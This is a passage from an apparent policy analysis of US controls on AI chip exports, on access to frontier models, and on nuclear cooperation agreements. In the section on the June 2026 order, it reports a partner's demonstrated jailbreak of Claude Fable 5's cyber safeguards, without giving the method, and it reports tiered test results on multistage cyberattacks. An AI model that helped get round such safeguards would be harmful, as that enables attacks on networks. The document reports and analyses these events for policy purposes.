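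The United States also offered China chips on conditions. A January 2026 rule (BIS, 2026) allowed case-by-case approval of certain less advanced chips for Chinese buyers. The recipient must show that its security procedures are sufficient, and the exports must not use up manufacturing capacity needed for American customers. The terms also include customer checks and a list of remote users. An independent laboratory in the United States must test each product, but only to confirm that the chip is no more powerful than the exporter claims.

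By March 2026 the administration was considering another general system. Press reports described a draft under which orders of up to 1,000 chips would receive a fairly simple review and larger orders a stricter one. For orders above 200,000 chips, the buyer's government would have to give security assurances and invest in American AI. The draft would therefore have extended terms like the UAE's to other countries.

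The tiered draft never became a rule. Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026) reports that BIS sent a replacement for the Diffusion Rule to the White House for review on 26 February and withdrew it on 13 March. The dates suggest the replacement was the tiered draft, though the official listing described it only as a "more streamlined framework".

Companies had meanwhile disagreed about whether a Chinese company's subsidiary in, for example, Malaysia could buy advanced chips. The Jakarta Post's *US to halt Nvidia AI chip shipments to Chinese firms outside China* (2026) traces the resulting loophole to the decision not to enforce the Diffusion Rule. BIS responded with guidance on 31 May 2026. According to CM Trade Law's *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D5 and Macau headquartered* (2026), BIS held that such sales had needed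 a licence since November 2023 and still did, wherever the subsidiary was.

### The easing for the UAE

The UAE's position improved further on 10 July 2026, when BIS announced that it was easing controls for the country, according to *Advancing national security through technology leadership and vigilant export controls*, the agency's page on current controls. The rule created an exception for transactions in which all the parties are on a list of entities approved in advance, so these parties no longer need a BIS licence for each shipment.

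The official reasons for easing the controls included the UAE's support for the United States in the conflict with Iran. The administration had also praised the country's promised investment and its commitment to protect American technology. That commitment bears on whether chips will be safe in Abu Dhabi, but military support does not. To the extent that the UAE's support in the conflict earned it lighter controls, the easing was a waiver, although advance approval still gives BIS some say over who receives the chips.

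Critics of the Gulf agreements have three main concerns. The first is diversion. G42 used to work with Chinese companies, though it has said it gave up its Chinese investments and removed Huawei's equipment. Chips that reach a friendly country can also be moved or rented out, although most of those in the May 2025 agreement were meant for American companies. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, replied that month that modern AI servers come in racks weighing about two tonnes, so an inspector could visit a data centre and count them. Such inspections could help detect large-scale smuggling, but not remote use by Chinese companies.

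Another concern is that the licence terms are secret, so neither congressional staff nor an allied government can easily judge whether G42 is meeting them or whether Humain received the same ones. American law generally keeps licence applications confidential to protect business information, and a detailed account of a data centre's defences would help thieves. Those are good reasons to withhold floor plans and prices, but weaker reasons to withhold the general conditions, since the US government published comparable ones in the Diffusion Rule.

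Critics also point to private financial ties. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in January 2026 that investors backed by G42's chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, had agreed shortly before Trump's inauguration to buy 49% of World Liberty Financial, a cryptocurrency company linked to the Trump family. The company replied that the purchase had nothing to do with chips, and the White House has denied any conflict of interest. No public evidence shows that the investment influenced a licence. The ties still strengthen the case for publishing the terms, which would be the simplest way to show that G42 had to meet the same standards as everyone else.

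### The remote access rule of November 2026

As American controls on China tightened, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand rose into the top ten importers of AI chips, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). Data centres there rented computing time on the chips to Chinese companies that could not lawfully buy them.

BIS released an interim final rule on this practice in mid-November 2026, and it took effect on 19 November. Such a rule applies at once, but the agency still invites comments and may revise it. BIS (2026) said in its press release that the rule was meant to ensure that companies could not use data centres in third countries to circumvent existing restrictions. It also described the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*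 (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had never seen a BIS rule that BIS had not written.

Exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere outside the United States if they know that the centre provides, or will provide, more than 12 million TPP to companies from a D:5 country or Macau. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), citing TechCrunch, puts this at about 750 H100 or H200 chips. It takes fewer of the newer chips to reach the threshold.

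The law firm WilmerHale, in *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), calls the threshold notably low, since the Diffusion Rule allowed a buyer more than twice as much without a licence. The amount of computing is still significant. DeepSeek reported using about 2.8 million chip-hours on a slightly weaker Nvidia chip to train its V3 model in 2024, and 750 chips can supply that many chip-hours in about five months.

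The rule covers any company that is headquartered in one of these countries or whose ultimate parent is, so it includes a Singaporean subsidiary of a Beijing company. It also covers computing provided "for" such a company. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), this includes a customer with no Chinese owner that trains models for a Chinese company, helps to train them or supplies them to one. An exporter may therefore need to know who its customers' own customers are working for or supplying.

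Capacity at separate sites counts together if the sites are linked and operate as a single resource. The wording suggests that sites with no such link count separately. A Chinese company that rented 600 H100s from each of two unrelated data centres would then stay under the threshold at both. BIS could respond by notifying particular companies that they need a licence, which the rule also allows.

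Exporters have to obtain evidence of how a data centre checks its customers, including who owns or controls them. If the data centre will not or cannot provide enough information, Holland & Knight and WilmerHale say BIS will presume the exporter knew of the prohibited use. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) instead describes the missing information as a warning sign that the exporter has to resolve before going ahead. On either reading, an exporter that ships without the information takes a serious legal risk.

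The duties continue after delivery. If a data centre later starts serving Chinese customers above the threshold, BIS treats the change of use as a new transfer that needs permission. WilmerHale notes that this applies even to operators that had no part in importing the chips, and to data centres run by American companies. Operators that already provided a "significant volume" of computing to such customers have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November, to obtain a licence. According to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026), the rule does not define "significant volume", but the 12 million TPP threshold is a reasonable guide.

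The main exemption is for "commercial recommender systems", such as the software that ranks products in an online shop or videos on a social network. The exporter must report the arrangement to BIS, and the computing may not be used for anything else. Systems that generate text, images, audio, video or software do not qualify.

Advanced chips sent to or within five more countries (Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil) now need a licence whatever their purpose, because BIS considers the risk of diversion there too high. BIS can add other countries to the list. A recipient with an American headquarters or ultimate parent is exempt if the supplier files monthly reports, so Amazon can expand in Singapore more easily than a Singaporean competitor can. Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026) notes that BIS may also penalise countries whose governments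 tolerate evasion, by restricting imports from them or downgrading their export status.

**The UAE.** The November rule appears to preserve most of what the UAE won in July, including the exception for approved entities. Holland & Knight lists the country among those facing a new licence requirement, but A&O Shearman explains that this applies only where the July rule would otherwise have required a licence. Applications also benefit from a presumption of approval. The drafters probably had to name the UAE because they were restoring an older system based on country groups and wanted to keep the remaining July requirement. An approved Emirati company should notice little difference until it rents more than 12 million TPP to Chinese customers, since no country is exempt from the data-centre control.

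**The end of the Diffusion Rule.** BIS also formally repealed the Diffusion Rule, including its country groups, quotas, validated status for data centres and control on model weights. It kept the provision that gives it authority over foreign-made products containing the controlled chips. Exporters now need destination licences mainly for three older country groups, with exceptions for some close partners, and for the UAE and the five new countries. Exports to India and Poland, both in the Diffusion Rule's middle group, no longer need one. Exports to Saudi Arabia do, but with a presumption of approval.

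Israel, a close partner of the United States, may find it harder to have its own chips made. The rule tightens controls on factories that make advanced chips for designers BIS has not approved, and Holland & Knight warns that Israeli designers cannot use the simplest route to acceptance.

The rule's legal basis is open to challenge. BIS had previously advised that renting out computing capacity was not an export, since the provider ships nothing to the customer. It had also supported a bill, which Congress has not passed, to give it authority over remote access. As WilmerHale observes, this makes it unclear whether BIS had the authority to impose every part of the rule.

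BIS argues that part of the restriction dates from 2023. The rules issued that year covered chips exported "for" a Chinese company, and BIS now says that this always included chips for a data centre where such a company was the main remote user, with more than half of the computing. It advises companies that broke this requirement to report themselves. As with the guidance in May, recipients learned in 2026 about duties that BIS dated to 2023. Conditional access works poorly when partners have not been told the conditions, because they cannot choose to meet them.

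Comments are open until January 2027. Legal 500 gives the deadline as 18 January and National Law Review as 19 January, perhaps because the 18th is a public holiday. No amendment appears to have been made by 3 December, when Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney described the original terms as still current. BIS has published instructions for the reports that exempt suppliers must file, and warns that the instructions may change.

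### A Malaysian data centre with a Chinese tenant

Suppose a Malaysian company owns a data centre in Johor with 4,000 H100s. It rents 600 of them to the Singaporean subsidiary of a company based in Shenzhen. At 15,800 TPP per chip, the rented chips total about 9.5 million TPP, which is below the threshold.

An Indonesian start-up with no Chinese shareholders rents another 300 chips, or about 4.7 million TPP. These chips do not count towards the threshold if the start-up is training a model for Indonesian banks, but they do if it is training one for a company in Shanghai. In the second case, the total rises to 14.2 million TPP and the data centre is over the threshold, even though its owner may never have seen the start-up's contract with the Shanghai company.

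Before November the owner could reasonably have thought it was complying with the rules. Even on BIS's own reading of the 2023 rules, the test was whether a Chinese company used more than half of the computing, and these two tenants together use 22.5%. The owner now has until 17 February to obtain a licence to keep serving both. It could instead reduce their combined share to about 750 chips. Moving some of the work to a second building would not help if the two sites operated as one system.

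The owner also wants to buy 1,000 more chips. Because the owner is a Malaysian company, the supplier needs a licence even if every Chinese tenant leaves. An American owner could buy the chips without a destination licence as long as the supplier reported the purchase each month, but would still need permission to serve the two existing tenants above the threshold.

The hardest part may be finding out who the data centres' tenants are. The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026) reports that Malaysia's trade ministry did not yet have details of operators' Chinese customers. Operators had never had to disclose them, and most had signed confidentiality agreements. Some operators offer colocation, where they provide the building and electricity and the tenant brings its own servers, so they may have little idea who is using the chips.

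Malaysia has chosen to cooperate. Trade minister Johari Abdul Ghani told data centres to follow the American rules and promised to inform all 117 approved projects, according to CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules*. His government plans to make data centres disclose their electricity consumption and the number of chips they import. It was still asking Washington what some of the requirements meant. Johari argues in Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions* that the United States should check the buyers itself and tell Malaysia which companies plan to bring in chips. This is reasonable, because BIS will know who has applied for a licence before the Malaysian authorities do.

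The economic cost looks manageable, though not trivial. The Malaysian bank CIMB estimated that, in the worst case, the restrictions could reduce Malaysia's growth in 2027 by 0.19 percentage points (The Straits Times, *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls*). That case assumes that data centres suffer six months of disruption and postpone a quarter of their construction.

### What the conditions cover

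The table groups the conditions by purpose. Where the United States has not published the terms, the entries are based on official statements and press reports.

| Measure | Condition | Type | Who checks | Is the text public? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft–G42 agreement, 2024 | Remove Chinese equipment; protect the technology supplied | Security | Microsoft | No |
| Microsoft–G42 agreement, 2024 | Follow laws on "responsible AI" | Safety or use limit; details unknown | Microsoft | No |
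| Diffusion Rule, January 2025 | Quotas; security standards and location limits for validated companies | Security | BIS, partly through company reports | Yes; never enforced and now repealed |
| US–UAE agreement, May 2025 | Prevent diversion; align national security rules | Security | Both governments | Summaries only |
| US–UAE agreement, May 2025 | Match data centres at home with investment in the United States | Investment | Both governments | Summaries only |
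| G42 and Humain approvals, November 2025 | Security and reporting requirements | Security | BIS | No |
| Rule on chips for China, January 2026 | Security procedures; customer checks; list of remote users; laboratory test of the chip | Security | BIS; independent laboratory for the chip | Yes |
| Draft of March 2026 | Government security assurances for the largest orders | Security | Not adopted | No |
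| Draft of March 2026 | Investment in American AI for the largest orders | Investment | Not adopted | No |
| UAE easing, July 2026 | All parties approved in advance | Security | BIS | Yes, for the rule |
| Remote access rule, November 2026 | Licence to provide more than 12 million TPP to D:5 or Macau companies; customer checks | Security | Exporters and data centres, then BIS | Yes |
| Remote access rule, November 2026 | Exempt computing used only for recommender systems | Use limit | Exporters report to BIS | Yes |
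| Remote access rule, November 2026 | Licences for five countries; monthly reports on exempt American recipients | Security | Suppliers, then BIS | Yes |

None of the published conditions covers how a recipient tests its models. The "responsible AI" clause in the Microsoft–G42 agreement or a confidential licence might cover testing, but no official statement mentions it. The investment conditions require even less on safety, since a new data centre in Texas does not make a model in Abu Dhabi safer.

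## Access to frontier models: the order of June 2026 and its effect on allies

A government that controls chip exports can withhold the next shipment, but chips already exported keep working. By contrast, a developer that runs a model on its own servers can cut off every user within hours. Customers cannot stockpile access, though they can often switch to another model the same day. The developer permanently loses this control if someone copies the weights.

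Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, distinguishes three things a government might restrict: the weights, dangerous answers, and any use of the running model. A control on weights would not affect ordinary users, who never receive them. A control on dangerous answers works only if the developer's filters work. A ban on all use by foreigners does not depend on the filters, but the developer has to know which users are foreign.

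A ban based on nationality is difficult to apply. Suppose a software company in Ohio has built Claude into the tool its engineers use to check code. The tool sends requests to Anthropic automatically under one company account, so Anthropic cannot easily tell whether a request came from an American, a Canadian colleague or a contractor in Poland. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a briefing by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, warns that customers would have to trace all such indirect uses to comply.

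### Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. The model could find unknown flaws in software and work out how to exploit them, which is as useful to attackers as to defenders. Anthropic therefore kept it from the public and gave access to about 50 mostly American organisations through Project Glasswing, so that they could repair their systems first. Only the governments of the United States and the United Kingdom had access, according to Information Age's *Anthropic gives Mythos AI to Australia's cyber defenders*.

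Anthropic soon proposed giving about 70 more organisations access to Mythos, and the White House objected. According to Hindustan Times' *White House Opposes Anthropic’s Plan to Expand Access to Mythos Model*, which carries a *Wall Street Journal* report, officials were worried about security, and some also feared that more users would leave Anthropic with too little computing power to serve the government well. The security concern had some basis, since Anthropic was investigating possible unauthorised access to the model, but the concern about computing power was unrelated to whether the new users could be trusted.

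OpenAI was less restrictive and opened its cyber models to vetted agencies at every level of American government. Gold (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants to put its most powerful model at all levels* that Sasha Baker, the company's head of national security policy, said OpenAI did not think it should be the only one to decide who got access.

In early June Anthropic expanded Glasswing to about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries. Information Age names Australia as one of these countries and, citing the *Financial Times*, lists eleven others, including France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and India. NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, were reportedly to get access too. Neither the UAE nor Saudi Arabia is among the countries named.

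### The order of 12 June

Anthropic also launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 in June, both built on the same underlying model. Fable 5, for the public, had safeguards meant to block dangerous cyber work, while Mythos 5, for selected organisations, had some of those safeguards removed.

On Friday 12 June, at 5:21 p.m. Washington time, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to obtain a licence before any foreign national, in the United States or abroad, could use either model. The requirement also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Because Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, it disabled both models for everyone within hours.

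The government did not publish the letter or its reasons, but David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, gave its side. He said a "highly credible trusted partner" had demonstrated a jailbreak, a way around the safeguards, that could make Fable 5 usable as a cyber weapon. According to Sacks, the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and used export controls only when Anthropic refused. The partner was reportedly Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies its computing power. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, writes that Amazon's chief executive took the findings to the Treasury secretary.

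The order may have had another motive. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) mentions a single-source report that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic said the government had never raised this with the company.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) disputes the seriousness of the jailbreak. The company had reviewed a demonstration in which the technique exposed a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could find without a bypass. Before the launch, testers including the US government and the UK AI Security Institute had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of cyber abilities. Anthropic conceded that someone would probably find one eventually, but argued that if one narrow bypass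 justified a recall, no developer could release a new frontier model. The argument is sound if the bypass was narrow, but that is disputed, and no independent body has published a finding on it.

### Is using a model an export?

The letter cited two legal provisions, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Section 4817(b)(1) of the export control statute allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations lets BIS tell a company it needs a licence when there is an unacceptable risk of an item reaching military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. BIS can do this by private letter, with immediate effect, and had previously used such letters to block chip sales to China.

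Neither provision states that using a model counts as exporting it. A user in Toronto who sends a question receives an answer, but not the model's weights or code. BIS's earlier opinions on remote computing, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, also suggest that such use is not an export.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers whether Commerce might respond that access could eventually give away the technology itself, since a rival could train its own model on a very large number of the original model's answers (distillation). The essay finds this unconvincing because the regulations do not treat showing a finished program to a foreigner in the United States as an export, even though a patient engineer could reconstruct its source code. Rozenshtein suggests more narrowly that an individual answer could be controlled technology if it contained information needed for a cyberattack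 tool. But the letter restricted whole models, not particular kinds of answer.

The order was also much broader than the provision on military intelligence, since it applied to Norwegians as well as Russians. Mayer Brown accepts that the concern about hostile intelligence services had a factual basis, but finds no precedent for a worldwide licence requirement on those grounds. Rozenshtein is more sympathetic and calls the legal framework at least plausible on its face. BIS had no ready-made rule to use instead, because it had stopped enforcing the Diffusion Rule's control on model weights.

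Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June. The government lifted the restrictions a week later, which removed the most pressing reason for a court to decide the question.

### How the restrictions ended

In a second letter, on 26 June, Lutnick exempted certain "trusted partners" from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (Albergotti and Smith, 2026) puts their number at more than 100, all American institutions. The exemption covered the partners' foreign employees, so a French engineer at an approved American bank could use Mythos 5 while France's cybersecurity agency could not. Fable 5 remained unavailable, although it had more safeguards. Releasing Mythos 5 first makes some sense if officials trusted their vetting of users more than the safeguards.

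On the same day, OpenAI limited the release of its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners at the government's request. Chief executive Sam Altman told staff that officials were approving access "customer by customer" and that this was not the company's preferred long-term approach, according to The News International's *White House restricts OpenAI's GPT 5.6 model release plans*. An executive order of 2 June had asked developers to submit models voluntarily for government testing up to 30 days before release, but the agencies had not yet set up the testing process.

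Commerce lifted the controls on both Anthropic models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to the public the next day. Anthropic had added classifiers, programs that screen for attempts to get round the safeguards, according to the German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity*. Washington kept its influence over who gets access. Constantin's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (2026) cites a July CNBC report that the government had to approve the partner lists for Glasswing and for Daybreak, OpenAI's equivalent. The White House described participation as voluntary.

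### What a conditional version would have required

The June order was in practice closer to a ban on foreigners than to conditional access, even though it allowed for licence applications. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* pointed out that Commerce had not explained what steps would resolve its concern. An allied government could not have regained access by testing its own models, improving its network security or vetting its staff, because the alleged fault was in an American product. Only Anthropic could address that fault, and it had no published standard to meet.

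Rasser proposes a graduated system. For a narrow jailbreak, the government would require a repair and monitoring. If a model gave moderate help to attackers, the developer would have to limit access and keep fuller logs. The government would impose temporary restrictions only for a dangerous capability whose safeguards people could bypass, and issue an emergency order only for an acute threat. A new agency would have 72 hours to check an urgent claim and 30 days to publish a written decision. That timetable could still have allowed an 18-day shutdown, so the main benefit would have been a written explanation that Anthropic and foreign governments could examine and answer.

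Rasser's proposal mostly binds developers. A version for allies would also need terms that a foreign agency could meet. The agency might have to name the staff who will use the model, test only systems it is authorised to test, keep logs and promptly report any bypass it finds. An agency that broke these terms would lose access, but other allies would keep theirs.

Britain could also have helped to check the jailbreak claim. Rasser estimates that CAISI, the American testing institute, has about 30 staff and funding equal to roughly a tenth of what its British counterpart spends. The British institute had already tested Fable's safeguards, yet the order barred its foreign staff from the model along with everyone else.

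Anthropic has since built something close to a conditional system itself. In October it merged Glasswing into a three-tier verification programme, which is described in Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026). The first tier covers defensive work such as analysing malware, and the second adds simulated attacks on systems the user has permission to test. The third is for organisations that test systems such as power grids and flight software, and Anthropic and the US government review those applicants together. Users generally have to let Anthropic retain data to check for misuse.

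Anthropic's own tests suggest that the tiers make a real difference to what the model will do. Anthropic gave Claude Opus 5.5 ten multistage cyberattack exercises, with five attempts at each. Without verification, the safeguards blocked all 50 attempts at the first prompt. The model completed four attempts under the first tier and 34 under the second. However, the tiers' conditions are use limits and security standards, so an allied agency can reach the top tier without showing that anyone in its country tests frontier models before releasing them.

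### What allies said and what they have received

The EU had spent weeks negotiating for access to Mythos. Anthropic offered it in early June, but the EU lost it days later, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). The order named only the two new models, so partners that already had the older Mythos Preview may have been able to keep using it.

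Al Majalla's *The G7 grapples with the politics of AI access* reports that French President Emmanuel Macron argued that Europe should not be denied tools that could protect its infrastructure, and that G7 governments discussed a "trusted partners" scheme. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2 July 2026) gives the most detailed record of allied reactions. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told reporters that the EU wanted to intensify its talks with Anthropic and could use OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber in the meantime, but that EU legislation was "not up for negotiation". Omran Sharaf, an Emirati assistant foreign minister, asked for trusted partners to be included so that all could apply similar standards "rather than having something that gets imposed". This is close to the case for conditional access, though it comes from a recipient. Axios also notes that the Commerce Department kept the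 power to withdraw access again.

British officials were better placed than most but still depended on Washington. The Next Web's *US control of frontier AI hangs over NATO’s Ankara summit* lists the United Kingdom among the few countries that could evaluate Mythos early. Senator Jeanne Shaheen planned to attend the July summit partly to reassure allies that the United States would not alienate them over access to models.

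Allied access has widened since then. OpenAI announced on 17 November that NATO's communications agency was using its cyber models. The Straits Times' *Defence alliance NATO partners with OpenAI on cybersecurity* adds that ENISA and the national agencies of France, Germany and Poland also partner with OpenAI, and that Ukraine uses the company's tools to protect civilian infrastructure.

India has access but limits its use. Its cybersecurity agency, CERT-In, received Mythos in the autumn and is testing it only on small datasets because it does not want to send sensitive government information to servers it does not control, according to The Indian Express' *Centre’s key cybersecurity agency secures access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI model*. CERT-In had recently disclosed that AI agents had broken into Indian companies' data, and the newspaper identified the agents as Anthropic's and OpenAI's.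 American agencies can avoid part of the data problem because Anthropic offers them Mythos 5.2 in GovCloud, a separate Amazon cloud for US government work, according to its *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden* (2026).

| Recipient | Anthropic's Mythos models | OpenAI's cyber models | Sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Government had Mythos Preview before the June expansion | Not reported | Information Age |
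| Australia | Security agencies and companies included in June | Not reported | Information Age |
| EU institutions | ENISA reportedly included in June; Commission still in talks in July | GPT-5.5-Cyber by July; ENISA a partner by November | Information Age; Axios; The Straits Times |
| NATO | Reportedly included in June | Daybreak tools, announced in November | Information Age; The Straits Times |
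| India | CERT-In, on a small scale | Not reported | The Indian Express |

It is less clear which allies can use OpenAI's strongest cyber model. The company launched GPT-6 Cyber, a version of GPT-6 Astra for security research, on 5 November (Riley, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber, an Astra model*). The announcement about NATO twelve days later referred to "advanced cybersecurity models", which may or may not include GPT-6 Cyber.

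### Was the order justified?

The order is easiest to defend as a precaution. Officials believed that someone had broken the safeguard that kept a public product from being used to attack computer networks. The danger was plausible, since Mythos had found flaws in classified American systems within hours during a government test, according to The Next Web. The government could reverse a mistaken shutdown, but it could not undo what a foreign intelligence service had learned. A ban limited to Chinese and Russian users would also have been easy to evade through an account in another country.

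This reasoning supports a short pause better than an 18-day one with no stated way to end it. It also raises the question of why the order covered only one company. Hoefer distinguishes two grounds for control. A government can restrict a model only if it adds to what an adversary can already do, or it can restrict any model with a dangerous capability, whatever else is available. If Anthropic was right that GPT-5.5 could find the same flaws, the order achieved little under the first approach and should have covered GPT-5.5 too under the second. The restrictions on GPT-5.6 two weeks later suggest the administration was moving towards the second approach.

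Those restrictions also weaken the suspicion that the government was simply punishing Anthropic, but do not rule it out. Hegseth publicly celebrated the June order, and Anthropic had to withdraw products already on sale, whereas OpenAI received a request before its launch. Brad Carson, who heads a political group campaigning for AI safety, called the process "ad hoc, personalised, opaque, possibly lawless". The administration can fairly reply that someone has to choose the first users of a dangerous model, and that a private company has no better claim to do so than an elected government. That is a reason to give officials a role in the choice, but it does not justify keeping their criteria secret.

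More than 100 American and allied cyber experts called for the restrictions to end, and critics argued that the order had weakened collective defence. The potential loss was considerable, since by Anthropic's count Glasswing partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July. But the order lasted less than three weeks, and older models remained available. Most allied governments had already waited eight weeks for Mythos Preview, partly because of Anthropic's caution, and that wait may have harmed them more than the order did.

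The order may also have encouraged allies to build their own systems. Kerry (2026) argues in *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models scorches its hopes* that it undercut the administration's campaign to export American AI. Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) reports that Sacks, who had defended the order, warned later in June that restricting access to the best American models could undermine Trump's strategy. Christakis argues in *The Anthropic episode* that Europeans should not read the order as a deliberate "kill switch" against them. Christakis is probably right about the motive, but the effect on a European hospital or bank that loses access to a model is the same even if the order was aimed at someone else.

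The evidence that allies are turning away from American suppliers is mixed. The EU had announced its plan to reduce dependence on foreign technology before 12 June, so the order cannot have caused it. NATO's work with OpenAI shows that allies still want American models, but the head of NATO's communications agency said the agency would use its data on costs and usage to "evaluate competing solutions", according to Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI gives NATO access to advanced cyber defense models*.

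## Precedents: how nuclear, aviation and financial rules were applied to allies

Long before it restricted AI chips or models, the United States had to decide how strictly to apply its rules to countries whose help it needed. It relaxed its nuclear rules several times for strategically important partners. American aviation officials have been stricter, and so has the international body that lists countries with weak controls on financial crime.

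### Nuclear cooperation agreements

American companies cannot sell power reactors or nuclear fuel to a country unless its government has an agreement with Washington under section 123 of the Atomic Energy Act. The United States has negotiated such agreements with 50 countries, Taiwan and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites, according to National Law Review's *United States Opens a New Chapter in Civil Nuclear Cooperation* (2026).

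At a minimum, the law requires a partner to promise to use what it receives only for peaceful purposes, to protect it from theft and to accept IAEA safeguards, the inspections and accounting that track nuclear material. The partner also needs American consent before it passes the material on, enriches it or reprocesses it. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, and reprocessing extracts plutonium from used fuel. Either process can produce material for reactor fuel or for the core of a bomb. If the partner tests a bomb, the United States can demand its material and equipment back. These terms limit use and set security standards but do little to prevent reactor accidents, a task that falls mainly to national regulators.

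An agreement that meets all the statutory terms takes effect after 90 days of continuous congressional session unless both houses pass a resolution against it. The president can veto that resolution, so in practice opponents need a two-thirds vote in each house.

American negotiators often ask for more than the law requires. Ford (2019), then assistant secretary of state, said in the speech *A New Approach to Civil Nuclear Cooperation Policy* that only two partners had made a legally binding promise not to enrich uranium or reprocess spent fuel. One already had a domestic law against it, and the other could not buy from anyone else. Ford did not name them, but the descriptions fit the UAE and Taiwan.

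In its 2009 agreement with the United States, the UAE gave up enrichment and reprocessing on its own soil. It also accepted the Additional Protocol, which gives IAEA inspectors more information and wider access to look for undeclared activity. American officials came to call these terms the "gold standard". Enrichment and reprocessing were of limited practical use to the UAE, which wanted power stations and could buy fuel abroad. An agreed minute to the text also lets the UAE ask to renegotiate if the United States gives another non-nuclear-weapon state in the Middle East more favourable terms.

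Saudi Arabia has now obtained such terms. It refused to renounce enrichment or adopt the Additional Protocol, and on 22 July 2026 it signed an agreement that requires neither. Ynet's *US intelligence warns Saudi Arabia has not ruled out nuclear weapons*, drawing on American press reports, describes how enrichment could follow. The two governments would first spend up to two years studying whether a Saudi plant made sense. If they agreed it did, American companies and their foreign suppliers would build one that could enrich uranium to 5%, and a further study could lead to enrichment to 20%. The Americans would control the plant and not share its technology.

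Those percentages make the risk look smaller than it is, because most of the work comes early. Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235, and weapons-grade uranium about 90%. By the standard measure of enrichment effort, reaching 5% takes more than three-quarters of the work needed to reach 90%, and reaching 20% takes about nine-tenths. (The exact shares depend on how much uranium-235 the plant leaves in its waste.)

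The administration argues that American control would prevent diversion and that Riyadh might otherwise turn to China or Russia. The Cato Institute's *Three Problems with the US-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026) counters that Washington demanded almost nothing in return. Trump had said Saudi Arabia would have to join the Abraham Accords, under which several Arab states recognised Israel, but the text he sent to Congress on 24 August contained no such condition. Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman said in 2018 that his country would seek a bomb if Iran built one, and American intelligence agencies concluded this year that Riyadh had not ruled out seeking one.

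Washington has kept some means of enforcement. Matthew Napoli, a senior official at the US nuclear security agency, warned that an independent Saudi enrichment programme would breach the agreement and could end cooperation, according to El Balad, an Egyptian news site. Two Democratic senators, Jeff Merkley and Ed Markey, proposed a resolution to block the agreement. On 3 December AGSI's *Congress and the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026) still predicted that the agreement would enter into force later that month, but said the next Congress could make it difficult to implement.

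The Saudi agreement is a retreat from the gold standard, but it doesn't waive the law, which never required a partner to renounce enrichment. Ford's speech gives the best defence of such a compromise. He argued that any American agreement protects against proliferation better than the same country's deal with another supplier would, so a negotiator who insists on perfect terms may end up with no agreement. This argument holds only if the partner actually has another supplier that would ask for less. It also leaves out the effect on the UAE, which accepted stricter terms and now has grounds to reopen them.

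### Do threats against allies work?

The political scientist Nicholas Miller looked at countries that never started a weapons programme, and so reached a more favourable view of American pressure than one based on the Saudi case, which might suggest that a valuable partner can simply refuse. *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (Miller, 2014) combined statistics on countries around the world from 1950 to 2000, a new dataset of American nonproliferation sanctions, and histories of the South Korean and Taiwanese programmes.

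Nicholas Miller found that sanctions had been ineffective at halting nuclear weapons programmes already under way since the late 1970s, when Congress wrote the threat of sanctions into law. But the threat had deterred states that depended on the United States for trade or protection from starting programmes. According to Brown University's profile of him, *Nicholas Miller*, nearly a dozen countries began weapons programmes between 1960 and 1980, and only a couple have done so since.

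Counting sanctions understates how well the threat of them works, because a threat that succeeds never has to be carried out. This is a selection effect. Suppose 20 governments are considering building a nuclear bomb. Sixteen depend heavily on the United States, expect sanctions and drop the idea. The other four go ahead and are sanctioned, and one of them then gives up. A researcher who counts only imposed sanctions will find one success in four, although 17 of the 20 governments gave up the idea.

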